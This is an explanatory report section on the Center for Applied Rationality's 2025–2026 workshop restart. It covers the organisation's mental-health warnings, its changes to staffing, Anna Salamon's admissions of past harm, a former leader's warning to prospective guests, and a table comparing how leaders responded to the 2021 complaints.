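CFAR was mostly inactive for about five years, apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. In *new cfar workshop pilot program* (2025), CFAR instructor Davis Kingsley describes how his plan to teach a few classes at a summer camp that June grew into a small workshop with several instructors. That September, CFAR announced two full-length pilots. CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program* calls the earlier one its first mainline workshop since 2022, and the second was due near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Kingsley and pregreene, announced another for that autumn in the San Francisco Bay Area.

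In the September announcement, CFAR warned that its workshops, like meditation retreats and philosophy books, may trigger mania or psychosis in people prone to them. It advised anyone with a history of either to stay away or at least talk to a psychiatrist first, and asked everyone not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs. Guests who decided within about two weeks that the workshop hadn't been worth it could ask for a refund, which CFAR had also offered in the past.

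The rule about drugs came from experience. Salamon knew of two manic or psychotic episodes among workshop guests, one of which seemed to begin after the guest tried cannabis that another participant had supplied. Both guests had probably had milder episodes before. As a rough comparison, she said she also knew of one episode among people who had signed up but not yet attended. She didn't say how large that group was, so the comparison can't show whether the workshops raised the risk.

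The warning is sensible, but it might not have stopped someone like Taylor, who had a family history of bipolar disorder but describes no earlier episode of her own. It also protects guests, whereas many of the 2021 complaints concerned staff. The more important change for staff is that instructors now work very part-time. CFAR says many used to work more than 60 hours a week. Salamon hopes that people who don't depend on CFAR for income or a sense of purpose will find it easier to question its work or quit.

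She also addressed debugging more directly than before. She called some of CFAR's techniques potentially invasive, and said they were "iffy at best" when people used them to get a colleague to work harder on a project they themselves cared about. She thus conceded much of what PhoenixFriend had said about power, though not that debugging was nearly unavoidable.

The new CFAR doesn't aim to recruit people for AI safety. Salamon said that at the old workshops she had been scared about AI all the time. She had judged guests largely by whether they might do AI safety research, donate, or spread the community's ideas, and had tried to do something *to* them. She thought this problem seemed to be solved. As evidence, she said she had felt relaxed at the November workshop, another instructor had liked the guests for the first time instead of feeling at war with them, and guests had greatly enjoyed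 an exercise in which they took turns telling each other how to help. These signs are encouraging, but they come mostly from the people running the workshop, and a guest who felt pressured might not say so on an exit survey.

Sabien, who had once run CFAR's main workshops, strongly advised his friends and family not to attend. He said he had seen firsthand that some staff "did not reliably have the best interests of participants at heart" and had other agendas, often undisclosed. He thought more than 95% of participants had been fine. In June 2022 he had warned at least one of the people involved not to take part in such a project, and received no reply.

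Salamon disagreed with him. She said that she and her colleagues had always felt a duty of care, and that she had generally told guests about any AI recruiting agenda that was relevant to them. She said her mistakes concerned how groups come to share beliefs, not basic honesty or kindness toward individuals. A reader pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased by it, and Salamon accepted that this might be so.

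But she also said that she had harmed people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. The people she harmed, most of whom weren't ordinary workshop guests, tended to badly want to matter to AI safety and to feel that their lives would be meaningless if they lost a job at CFAR or MIRI. She thought this fear might have caused them trouble even without her, and that she had since become better at avoiding such harm.

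This is probably the most important statement by either organization's leaders about the causes of harm. Salamon describes a combination of fear about AI, dependence on a job and psychological pressure from a leader, which is roughly what the institutional explanation predicts. She doesn't say how many people she harmed or how badly, and she doesn't mention psychosis when discussing the harm.

Her comments on Vassar also fit poorly with a simple version of the outside-influence explanation. At the end of 2025 she credited him with teaching her a lot about rationality and helping to change her mind in 2020. She said she still wouldn't want him at an introductory workshop, though she might invite him to a reunion of past participants. Her reason was that CFAR's network suits people who follow ordinary social rules and expect others to do so. She didn't say there whether she thought he had contributed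 to anyone's breakdown.

### What outsiders can check

The responses look quite different when set against the four tests.

| Response | Answered specific claims | Admitted fault | Changed a practice | Let outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021 | Yes, where Taylor cited him | On a few points | Promised more candor in public statements | Hardly |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Criticized an omission | None reported | None reported | No |
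| Salamon, 2021 | Some | Extensively | Looser structure, hourly pay | Offered help with a staff survey |
| CFAR, 2025–2026 | Some, several years late | Yes | Part-time staff, no AI recruiting, health warning | Partly |

Nearly every response is weakest on outside checking. Nobody seems to have carried out the anonymous staff survey that Salamon offered to help with in 2021. Sabien, a former senior employee, gave only a general warning and said constraints kept him from being more specific about what he had seen. A reader replied that such a warning would leave people gossiping for years about charges CFAR could not answer. That is a real drawback, but a vague warning from someone in his position is still more useful to a person choosing a workshop than silence.

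CFAR has become more open. Salamon admitted that she used to withhold information so that people couldn't criticize CFAR's plans. In the fundraising post, CFAR published its finances, described its unsolved problems, and acknowledged that Sabien and some other former colleagues had doubts about the restart. It also disclosed that it might bring back a co-founder whom it had earlier barred from staff and volunteer roles, so that donors who objected could decide not to give. Salamon said she would review CFAR's principles every three months and announce any change. She also said she would close CFAR if it couldn't follow the most important principle, which is meant to keep it from relying on staff, guests or donors whom it leaves worse off.

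She said that the principles weren't promises, and she listed "full protection" among the things CFAR doesn't treat as its highest priority. This is honest, since a workshop that asks people to rethink their lives can't remove every risk, but it makes independent checking more important. The safeguards in the September 2025 announcement don't include an outside reviewer or an independent person to hear guests' complaints. CFAR's handbook is free to read, but *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account from February 2026, describes finding surprisingly little online about what happens at a workshop.
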